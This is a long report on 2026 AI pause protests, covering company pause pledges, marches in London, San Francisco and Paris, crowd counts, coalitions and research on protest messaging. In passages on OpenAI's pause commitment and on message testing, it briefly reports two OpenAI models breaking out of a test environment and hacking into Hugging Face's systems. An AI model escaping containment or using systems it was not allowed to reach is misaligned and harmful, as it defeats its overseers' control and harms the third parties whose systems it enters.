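Meta might be one such company. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in July 2026 that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Chinese companies are a bigger obstacle, because protesters in San Francisco and London have little influence over them. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down.

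This also makes the pledge easy to make, because an executive who is sure that somebody will refuse can promise to pause, look responsible and never have to stop. One of Trazzi's critics therefore thought Hassabis should ask governments to stop everyone, since companies would not all agree unless the American government told them to. A defender of the demand replied that it was meant to be easy to accept. DeepMind might then say yes, which would be a publicity victory for the movement and would make silence more awkward for the other companies.

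The defender is right that a pledge could have political value even if it didn't directly lead to a pause. A minister considering a compulsory pause would know which companies had already said they could accept one. Campaigners could also ask for a weaker condition, such as a pause once the companies with most of the world's advanced chips had signed. Those companies would then have to accept that the others might catch up, a much larger risk if the others are months behind rather than years.

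### Promises to pause alone

On 24 February 2026, while Trazzi's allies were preparing to ask for conditional promises, Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause. According to wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

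People who followed the policy closely disagreed about how much Anthropic had promised. One participant in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* conceded that an early description of such policies did not explicitly mention a unilateral pause. But the description did say that a company would delay development if its protections were not ready, and the participant thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for when rivals kept going. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

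Anthropic blamed its competitors for the change, and a conditional pledge is meant to solve the problem of competition. The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", which the company kept in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that July. The protesters did not treat the appendix as the pledge they wanted, and they asked Amodei for that pledge less than a month after the new policy took effect.

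OpenAI retained a promise to pause in the most extreme cases, but it decides for itself when one has arrived. In July 2026 it disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the "critical" level at which OpenAI had pledged to stop development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the company paused parts of its frontier development after the incident. A company will apparently stop some work voluntarily when the danger is concrete enough, but the protesters want much more than that.

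### Stop the AI Race marches in San Francisco

By March 2026 Trazzi was speaking for Stop the AI Race, a campaign built around the demand he had made outside DeepMind. For Saturday 21 March it called a march to three companies, asking each chief executive to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory did too. Stop The AI Race (2026) published the timetable:

- **12:00:** rally and speeches at Anthropic, 500 Howard Street
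- **1:30:** walk to OpenAI in Mission Bay, with speeches at 2:15
- **2:45:** walk to xAI in the Mission District, with short speeches at 3:30
- **4:00:** celebration in Dolores Park

Google was not on the route. In an earlier invitation, Stop The AI Race (2026) explained that "Demis has taken the first step" and that it was now the turn of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei. The group also mentioned independent auditors who would check that companies complied, the kind of verification a prisoner's dilemma requires.

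The organisers used the companies' own words against them, but not always accurately. They quoted Amodei as saying he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race. The Forum's transcript has "work out", which means much the same, but Amodei was talking about what might happen once China could no longer get the chips. They also wrote that Anthropic had "quietly dropped" its commitment to pause, although Anthropic (2026) had announced the new policy on its website the day it took effect.

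Their use of OpenAI's charter was more misleading. They said OpenAI had already committed to stop competing if another laboratory was closer to AGI. OpenAI did promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was about to succeed, but also to start helping it. Both companies would then be working to build AGI sooner, which is nearly the opposite of a pause.

The event page lists 189 people as having gone, but that number probably reflects sign-ups. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026), a report for the local television station, described "dozens" of protesters outside Anthropic. Both figures could be right if some people registered but stayed home, or joined later along the route. Even the lower figure is well above the dozen or so who protested outside OpenAI in May 2024.

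Trazzi told Campbell that once everyone had agreed to the conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI." Agreeing first and settling enforcement later would work in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma companies would have no reason to keep to the agreement until they knew how the pause would be enforced.

Campbell reported no reply from any of the three companies and devoted much of her report to a White House plan for AI legislation. The organisers soon called a second march with the same request. Stop The AI Race (2026) addressed it to Hassabis as well as Amodei and Altman, so the organisers no longer treated his answer at Davos as enough. That summer, Trazzi argued in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that chief executives who say what they expect to do have not committed to doing it.

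On 28 July Amodei signed a more formal statement, "Pacing the Frontier", along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. Such tools could provide the verification that the pledge lacks. But the signatories did not promise to use them, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that those who ran the companies did not need Washington's help because they "could just stop".

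## Larger marches and wider coalitions in 2026

Three weeks before Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco, PauseAI UK drew a much bigger crowd in London by sharing a march with campaigners who cared more about jobs, children and corporate power than about extinction. Similar alliances formed in Britain and the United States over the rest of the year, and not all of their members wanted a pause.

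### King's Cross, 28 February

The march began outside OpenAI's London office on Pentonville Road and went past the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull The Plug, a group only a few months old, and several smaller partners. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and called the march the largest ever protest "focused specifically on AI".

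PauseAI wanted the chief executive of every AI company to support a "pause in principle". PauseAI explained on its event page that this meant backing a pause if every other player paused too and independent auditors checked that companies and countries complied. Michaël Trazzi had asked Demis Hassabis for something close to this, and PauseAI treated Hassabis's "I think so" at Davos as a win. "So one down, two to go!" it wrote, referring to Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

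The partners had other priorities. Mad Youth Organise wanted a tax on big technology companies to pay for mental health programmes, according to Real Media's *Pull the Plug*. Assemble promotes citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and decide on policy. One speaker, Rachael Kent of King's College London, had won a £1.5 billion case against Apple over its App Store prices. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* noted that she talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI.

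The marchers were just as varied. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators carried a flag reading "AI is the thief of everything", which one of them had spent six hours making. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that today's models could cause a catastrophe, but his main worry was still extinction, caused by something like Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. PauseAI's page called the event an "AI Safety March" in one version and "March Against the Machines" in another.

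Estimates of the crowd varied widely. Transformer put it at 300 at its peak, while Pull The Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion in a church afterwards. Real Media reported "a couple of hundred". In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a hostile column evidently about the same event, Evans (2026) counted 100 at the opening rally. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". Most accounts fit a crowd of about 300, and nothing else supports the volunteer's figure.

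### Downing Street in September

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in early September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the risk of extinction above 10%. Within days, PauseAI UK protested at the gates of Downing Street.

*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had just signed up to the campaign. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told Foot that the group had grown steadily for three years "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed". He thought his demand was easier to meet than those of climate campaigners, because nobody had to use less energy. "We are just asking not to develop the next generation of AI," he said. That would still require the companies to give up the products they expect to earn the most from.

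Foot dates the protest to Tuesday 15 September, while IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026) dates it to the Wednesday. Foot is more likely to be right because he interviewed Miller and printed photographs of the protesters, whereas IBTimes UK used a stock picture. Neither report gives the number of protesters.

On the same Tuesday, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told the annual Trades Union Congress that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of those developing AI. She said it was ready to work with other countries on safety. But she was responding to warnings from inside the industry, and she did not offer a pause.

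Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer, helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon's resignation, apparently this one. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* reports that she put her astrophysics degree at the University of Leicester on hold because she believes AI could wipe out humanity within two years. "I do cry about it a few times a week," she told the magazine. She once hoped to extend human life, and still sees promise in AI.

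### The National Walkout to Freeze AI, 20 October

The year's most ambitious American protest came from outside the AI safety movement. KQED reported that climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour leaders launched Irreplaceable in August to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and push Congress to regulate it. Two months later, they called on people across the country to walk out of work or class on a Tuesday.

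Irreplaceable's campaign page lists 18 partners. They include:

- **Climate and environment:** Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders, and Food & Water Watch
- **Labour:** National Nurses United
- **Women's and civil rights:** Women's March, UltraViolet and 18 Million Rising
- **Young voters:** Gen-Z for Change and Voters of Tomorrow
- **Consumer protection:** Public Citizen
- **AI:** Stop the AI Race

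PauseAI US is not on the list. The organisers appealed to supporters of several causes. Irreplaceable promised that people would refuse to sacrifice their careers, backyards, privacy or lives to AI companies' profits. These refer to jobs, data centres, surveillance and extinction, and the page also mentions climate damage and the theft of creative work.

Activists rallied in about 50 cities and college campuses, including Los Angeles and New York. In Boston, organisers expected students from seven universities, including Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to gather outside the State House. The Massachusetts AI Action Network sponsored the Boston rally, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026).

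Only about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, KQED reported. Their signs read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Jeremy Ornstein of Irreplaceable led the rally, and Max Blair of Stop the AI Race was among the speakers.

If every site had drawn as many people as San Francisco, the national total would have been about 1,200. This is only an illustration, because a lunchtime campus rally may attract far more people than a protest at an office building on a working day. But the San Francisco turnout does show that a long list of partners is a poor guide to attendance. An organisation can endorse a protest quickly, but persuading its members to leave work takes much longer, and Irreplaceable was only two months old.

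The organisers compared themselves to the nuclear freeze campaign, which brought a million people to New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982. According to Irreplaceable, experts had called the idea naive, and then "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This makes the march sound more decisive than it was, because the superpowers never adopted the freeze and the first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles came five years later. The marchers also wanted both superpowers to stop together, which is closer to PauseAI's treaty than to a freeze that Congress would impose on American companies alone.

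### From the American embassy to the Chinese one, 14 November

Three and a half weeks later, the protesters in Paris addressed both the American and Chinese governments. Stop the AI Race and Pause IA, the French branch of PauseAI, called a march from the American embassy to the Chinese one. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reported before the march that they wanted an international treaty to halt the AI race.

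The organisers chose the date because President Trump was due in China on 18 November for a summit of Asian and Pacific countries, where he would meet President Xi Jinping. The marchers asked the two men to make a deal there, according to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's notice, *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*. The route was also deliberate, with a stop planned at each embassy and a finish at the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. The notice also announced marches that day in San Francisco, New York and Washington.

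This demand was more specific than any made in the October walkout, and it addressed the main objection to a national freeze, which is that China would carry on. The marchers had less influence over it than over their other demands, because neither president is accountable to voters in Paris.

### Two marches from the BBC to Downing Street

A week later, on 21 November, PauseAI UK led a march from the BBC's headquarters in central London to Downing Street. About 1,000 people came, most of them young, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS. They asked for a treaty that would halt the training of the most advanced models and set binding rules for developing them. One marcher wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence and compared it to the ban on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as Joep Meindertsma had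 done at the time of the Bletchley summit.

The marchers ended at Downing Street because they wanted a British law as well. In October the House of Commons Library, which briefs members of parliament, had noted that Britain still had no law specifically about AI.

On 5 December Pull The Plug led its own march from the same starting point to the same destination. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026) reports that hundreds of people took part. People carried giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The climate group Extinction Rebellion helped to organise the march, and the police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026).

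Much of the December march was about data centres. Thirty-five people had come by coach from north Devon, where XLinks plans a huge data centre and battery storage site near Great Torrington. Cheryl, a farmer and local councillor, feared for the water supply after a year of drought. XLinks says its cooling system would recycle water and not drain local supplies. Another campaigner, Paul, complained that there had been "no genuine consultation".

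At the rally, Hajera of the campaign group Nijjor Manush attacked plans for a data centre at the old Truman Brewery in east London, in a borough with a severe housing shortage. A student called Thea spoke about graduating into a stagnant economy. The marchers from Devon and the opponents of the brewery plans could both win if the developers built elsewhere, without any change to how companies train AI.

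### Pull The Plug's demand

Pull The Plug calls on the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and to carry out whatever they decide. If the government refuses, the group says it will hold an assembly itself. Despite its name, the group does not call in its own texts for AI to be switched off, and it says on its *About Us* page that its members are neither "against tech" nor "anti-AI".

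Pull The Plug's invitation to the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, calls for "greater democratic oversight and regulation". Its complaints include misinformation, surveillance, the theft of copyrighted work, and damage to the environment and public services. It does not mention a pause or extinction. People signing up could choose to march with a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, or tick "Other".

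Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped found Extinction Rebellion, set up the group at the end of 2025. Transformer notes that climate campaigners have also often asked for citizens' assemblies, with little success.

PauseAI wants a pause, while Pull The Plug wants a binding assembly to decide AI policy. The assembly might vote for a pause, which would please PauseAI. It might equally vote for stricter rules on deepfakes and leave frontier training alone, and Pull The Plug would have to accept that as a success. A government could also take a year to hold the assembly and let companies train larger models in the meantime.

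The difference was already visible in February. In the joint march's press release, Miller called a pause "the only sensible option". The Pull The Plug spokesperson quoted in the same release didn't mention a pause, but complained that politicians were letting AI change people's lives and "we didn't get any say in it". Some of the group's allies went further. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote of the march, "We were asking for a pause."

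### What a pause would do for each cause

A pause in training more capable AI models would give the protesters who fear extinction what they want, but it would do much less for most of the others who marched in 2026.

Workers are losing jobs to models that companies already have. Huck cites a survey in which 35% of graduates thought AI threatened their career prospects. A pause might spare them from the next model, but employers would keep learning to use the current ones, and PauseAI wants nearly all existing AI to stay legal. Those graduates need employment law, retraining or a share of the profits.

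Surveillance depends even less on frontier models. Governments and companies can track faces and search messages with ordinary software, so campaigners who oppose surveillance need limits on how people use AI, even if there are also limits on building it.

Artists mostly want consent and payment. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes how their complaints about AI-generated "slop" grew from social media posts into organised campaigns over copyright, jobs and creative control. Companies have already trained today's models on artists' work, and a pause would not undo that. A licensing law would require companies to pay artists, but those that could afford the licences could still train models as large as they liked.

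Opposition to data centres is the cause that overlaps most with the case for a pause, because companies need data centres to train frontier models. On 3 November American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). If enough towns refuse, training becomes slower and more expensive, even if the voters aren't motivated by AI safety. But companies can build in another county or country, and a town that objects to its water bill may welcome a data centre that uses less water.

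### How many people came

The table gives the protests for which somebody reported a number. None of the figures comes from the police.

| Date | Protest | People | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | London, Google DeepMind | 2 | Organiser (Miller, speaking to Foot) |
| 23 May 2023 | Brussels, Microsoft | 5 | Press (Politico) |
| 12 February 2024 | San Francisco, OpenAI | Dozens | Press (VentureBeat) |
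| 13 May 2024 | London, science ministry | About 20 | Press (Gordon) |
| 13 May 2024 | San Francisco, OpenAI | About 12 | Press (KQED) |
| 21 November 2024 | London | 10 | Organiser's sign-up page (PauseAI) |
| 9 February 2025 | London, Parliament Square | About 20 | Press (Valentine Jones) |
| 30 June 2025 | London, Google DeepMind | A few dozen | Press (Transformer) |
| 28 February 2026 | London, King's Cross | About 300 | Press (Transformer) and organiser (PauseAI) |
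| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco, three AI companies | Dozens | Press (Campbell) |
| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco, OpenAI | About 24 | Press (KQED) |
| 21 November 2026 | London, BBC to Downing Street | About 1,000, or "hundreds" | Press (CiudadCCS and Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026)) |
| 5 December 2026 | London, BBC to Downing Street | Hundreds | Press (Murden) |

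London's crowds clearly grew. Even if only 400 people marched on 21 November, that is 20 times as many as were in Parliament Square 21 months earlier, a difference too large to be a plausible counting error. There was no such growth in San Francisco, where dozens of people protested in February 2024 and about two dozen in October 2026, although AI was in the news far more by then.

The rate of growth is much less certain. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, written in the first half of 2026, Miller estimated that attendance had doubled about every seven months, though he called the pattern only "(very) roughly exponential". Readers can check this estimate by dividing the later protest's attendance by the earlier one's, working out how many doublings that makes, and dividing the months between the two protests by the number of doublings.

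London's crowd stayed at about 20 from May 2024 to February 2025. If "a few dozen" means 40, it then grew from 40 to 300 in the eight months to February 2026, doubling about every 2.8 months. From then until 21 November, just under nine months, it grew from 300 to 1,000, doubling about every five months. If the November crowd was 500, the doubling time was about twelve months.

These figures look more like a few sudden jumps than a smooth curve, and each jump has a likely cause. PauseAI had a partner organisation to share the work in February, and Coxon and Hubinger had made extinction a front-page subject before November. Miller described an exponential curve to Foot, but his remark in the same interview that everything had changed "last week" fits sudden jumps better.

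In one scenario Rehman sets out for PauseAI UK, protests keep doubling in size every seven months until an AI disaster brings a million people to Westminster. Growing from 1,000 people to a million would take ten doublings, or almost six years at that pace. That is too slow for anyone who shares his two-year forecast, so the plan relies heavily on a disaster that frightens the public without being fatal.

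The table also leaves out protests that nobody counted, including the one at Downing Street in September and the Paris march. It mixes estimates by journalists who were there with figures that may come from the organisers. Mills gives the same figure of 1,000 for 21 November and adds that PauseAI described the rally as its largest, so the figure may also be PauseAI's.

"Largest ever" is also a poor guide to size, because a movement that starts with two people can break its own record many times and still be small. PauseAI used the phrase for its plans in *Tomorrow the largest AI Safety protest ever* in October 2023. It announced its "biggest ever protest" in *PauseCon London 2025*, and by Transformer's account only a few dozen people came. One sign-up form for the February march, *March Against The Machines*, even advertised it as "the first-ever AI march in the UK".

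Sign-ups may overstate active support. If at least 20,000 people joined PauseAI's campaign in September, the number who marched in November was at most 5% of that total. Foot doesn't say what signing up involved, and it may have required only an email address.

### More people or a clearer demand

Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI's international organisation, argued for a coalition in his speech outside Google DeepMind in February. He told the marchers that they had come with different concerns, from safety and labour to art and human dignity, and had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". He said politicians should listen because such different people agreed. Lurken of Pull The Plug told Transformer that campaigners did not have to choose between harms that AI causes today and "less likely but very serious" ones in the future. She thought the two sides had to come together to have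 any impact.

Miller also considered the march a success. He wrote that PauseAI and Pull The Plug had taken part "in equal numbers", although one marcher guessed from the online sign-ups that Pull The Plug had brought three times as many people as PauseAI.

Yet Miller is wary of "large short-term incentives to water down our demands" and is glad that PauseAI has its demand in its name, which makes it harder to abandon. He thinks worries about jobs and autonomous weapons are legitimate and also a "stepping stone" to worrying about extinction. He also thinks PauseAI can grow faster than groups that campaign on present harms, because every advance in AI brings it new recruits.

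Some marchers felt the demand had already got lost. One, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, wrote afterwards that most of the speeches were a general left-wing attack on technology companies, with only a few references to extinction. That marcher would join PauseAI again, but probably not alongside groups with such a different message. A PauseAI volunteer replied that the march had drawn more people than before and that the message had suffered little. The volunteer thought talk of companies taking power from ordinary people was a sensible way to introduce the fear of losing control to machines.

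A marcher from the other side, sayyesdono, made the reverse complaint in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*. They disliked the "doomer" rhetoric and thought speakers were hyping AI by making it sound so powerful. They considered talk of extinction the worst possible basis for a popular front.

Both marchers had good reason to be uncomfortable. A coalition is useful to PauseAI only while its partners stay, and a government could satisfy most of them without slowing AI. It could pay artists through a licensing scheme, move a data centre away from Great Torrington and set up a citizens' assembly. PauseAI would then be left with the people who had come for a pause, and ministers could say they had listened to the marchers. However, a government that ignores 20 people outside a ministry has no reason to make concessions to anyone.

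Irreplaceable tried to limit the problem by asking its 18 partners to support one demand, a freeze, for whatever reasons they liked. That is clearer than a march where each group brings its own policy, but it doesn't settle what would end the freeze. A nurses' union and an AI safety group could give very different answers.

The turnouts do not show that a broader message brings more people. PauseAI UK's November march for a treaty drew at least as many people as Pull The Plug's march two weeks later, if the figure of 1,000 is right. The October walkout had the most partners but the smallest crowd counted that year. But the November treaty march followed PauseAI's best autumn for publicity, and some people may not have wanted to march again so soon.

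Marching separately at least let each group say what it wanted, but it also meant that protesters outside the prime minister's house asked him for two different things within 15 days. One group asked Andy Burnham for a treaty to stop frontier training, and the other asked him to let the public decide.

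## What the protests have changed

London's marches grew, but a bigger crowd matters only if it leads to something else. Protesters hoped to change four things, and each would leave its own kind of evidence:

- **Press attention.** News outlets would run stories about AI risk that they would not otherwise have run.
- **Public opinion.** People who saw or read about a protest would answer survey questions differently from similar people who did not.
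- **Company conduct.** A company would do what protesters asked, and sooner than companies that nobody had protested against.
- **Law.** Legislators would credit the protesters, or change their votes after hearing from them.

Timing alone is a poor guide to whether a protest caused a change. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man misidentified by a facial recognition system, helped activists force San Francisco to ban the technology. But Detroit police arrested Williams in 2020, the year after San Francisco passed its ban.

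### Press attention

The evidence that the protests had an effect is strongest for press coverage, because some stories would not exist without them. These include TIME's article about Google DeepMind and the stories about the hunger strikes. PauseAI also says that The Guardian, The Independent and the Wall Street Journal illustrated articles about public worry over AI with photographs of protesters' placards. If so, the demand for a pause also reached people who were reading articles that weren't about protests.

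It is not known whether the protests increased total coverage of AI risk. Many stories appeared when journalists were already covering another event, such as Altman's visit to London in 2023 or the launch of GPT-4o. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, rather than a march, made extinction front-page news.

Campaigners can also pay for attention. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A video the group paid an established creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. A view may last only a few seconds, so these numbers are weak evidence of persuasion, but very few protests can have reached that many people.

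### What other movements achieved

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops won something close to a pause. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Major supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their products in 1998. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which halted approvals across the European Union for several years. The campaigners achieved this without enormous marches. One small group made the news by occupying Monsanto's headquarters dressed as superheroes.

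The protesters against GM food also had a lot of help. Mad cow disease had already frightened people about their food, and Green parties were in several national governments. Shoppers gained little from GM ingredients, so supermarkets could drop them cheaply. AI companies are harder to pressure, because many people find their products useful and their investors are betting on profits years away. A European government could also refuse a crop on its own, whereas PauseAI's proposed treaty needs both the United States and China. The GM case suggests that small protests can matter when the public is already uneasy, but it cannot show how much they contributed, because the food scares, the press coverage and the campaigns all happened at once.

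Experiments are better at separating causes. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a British trial. The researchers collected two years of mainstream news articles about disruptive environmental protests, picked 100 at random and showed each one to about 26 people. They compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read no article. Reading about a protest made the environment come to mind more readily as an issue. The trial measured attitudes just after people read a single article, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

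The "radical flank effect" matters more for the split between PauseAI and Stop AI. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants supported a moderate group more when the movement also had a radical one. Radical tactics, rather than radical aims, produced this effect, because the tactics made the moderates look reasonable by comparison.

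A similar effect appeared outside the laboratory after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. The share of the British public that supported the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. But people who had felt little connection to moderate climate groups tended to become less supportive of climate policies the more they heard about the protests.

Radical tactics usually damage people's view of the activists who use them. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or a protest in which activists blockaded and spray-painted property. The harsher tactics alienated people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that these tactics reduced support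 for the wider movement or for climate action.

If AI protest works like climate protest, Stop AI's blockades probably hurt Stop AI and may have helped PauseAI. But that depends on whether people can tell the two groups apart. Friends of the Earth had been famous for decades when Just Stop Oil appeared, while PauseAI and Stop AI are both new and have similar names. None of these experiments tested the effect of an alleged attempt to kill a chief executive.

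Campaigners also have little control over how journalists describe them. In *Do Words Matter?*, Testori (2026) found that both media framing and activists' tactics were associated with people's judgements of climate activism. Those judgements were associated with whether people would make personal sacrifices to support climate action.

### Tests of what AI protesters say

No experiment seems to have tested how seeing an AI protest affects people. Researchers have tested the messages protesters use, however, and messages about extinction do badly at getting people to act.

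Social Change Lab ran the largest such test in March 2026, a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. It measured how willing people were to act after reading about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) gives some of the scores:

| Harm | Mobilisation score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

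These are index scores, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is better evidence than a stated intention, though signing a petition is much easier than going on a march.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach and colleagues, tested messages with 1,063 people and also found that extinction did poorly. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the end of humanity to their own lives. Jobs and children were the most mobilising subjects in this test, but job loss came well below the environment in the British trial. The research therefore gives campaigners a clearer idea of what to avoid than of what to put first.

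A longer argument may still change minds. At Harvard in March 2026, 89 people completed the same survey before and after an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to come and was already worried, and there was no comparison group. The event also lasted an evening, far longer than the few seconds of attention a passer-by gives a protester with a placard.

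Campaigners can combine the two approaches by starting with familiar problems. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the version that worked with all the groups began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then described the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, before turning to catastrophe. PauseAI had already tried something like this in its 2026 campaign "AI is not just coming for your job".

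Timnit Gebru has objected that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, but the one large test of this claim went against it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. These results concern only public worry, so politicians and journalists might still neglect one problem for the other.

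### Why majorities stay at home

Polls have favoured the protesters from the start. In April 2023, a month before the first protest, YouGov already found that more than half of Americans would support a pause on some kinds of AI development. PauseAI therefore can't take credit for creating that majority, and later polls have asked the question in several ways:

- **Superhuman AI.** The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. In all, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.
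- **Slower progress.** In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if companies then developed AI more slowly.
- **Losing to China.** Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters from April 2026. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question said that the United States might lose its lead.

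The last question is the hardest test because it includes what people would give up for safety. Few people would say yes to building something before anyone has shown it to be safe, so the first question makes a pause seem to have almost no downside. Campaigners also commission many of these polls. AIPI (2026), a think tank that surveyed 1,007 likely voters that June, argued that pollsters have rarely measured preferences on AI rules against their trade-offs.

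At least one trend in public opinion went against the protesters. The Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, reported that concern about losing control of AI, the protesters' main fear, had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. A drop that steep may partly reflect different questions or samples, but it offers no evidence that the early protests were spreading that fear.

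*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's plan for the British trial, called the distance between concern and action a "mobilization gap". Answering a pollster takes a minute, and someone can sincerely want a pause while caring much more about rent or hospitals. Personal ties matter too. Sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who had volunteered for Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Those who went were not much more convinced than those who withdrew, but they had more friends who were going. Most people who would like AI to slow down probably don't know anyone who protests about it.

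Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Holly Elmore as suggesting that PauseAI US's crowds are also small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

Opponents of data centres have found it easier to mobilise. A petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a project, while about 300 people came to PauseAI's London march that February. Signing is easier than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But the townspeople could see the site, knew which officials would decide and could win within months, whereas PauseAI's marchers were asking two superpowers for a treaty.

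### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Google published its safety reports faster after PauseAI's campaign, but press criticism and European law explain the change at least as well. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further than Google by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six staff of the testing organisation METR now had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the METR staff's reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

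The arrangement goes beyond PauseAI's June 2025 demand that Google say who tests each model and when. But it is voluntary, and no law would stop either company from ending it.

The evidence that protesters caused it is weak. They had asked for independent checks, but METR and many researchers had also done so for years, and neither company credited a protest. The Hugging Face incident in July is a more direct reason, since it raised doubts about whether a company could contain its own models. Coxon's resignation and other employees' public warnings then put pressure on both companies from people they could not dismiss as outsiders. Even for these events, the main evidence of influence is their timing.

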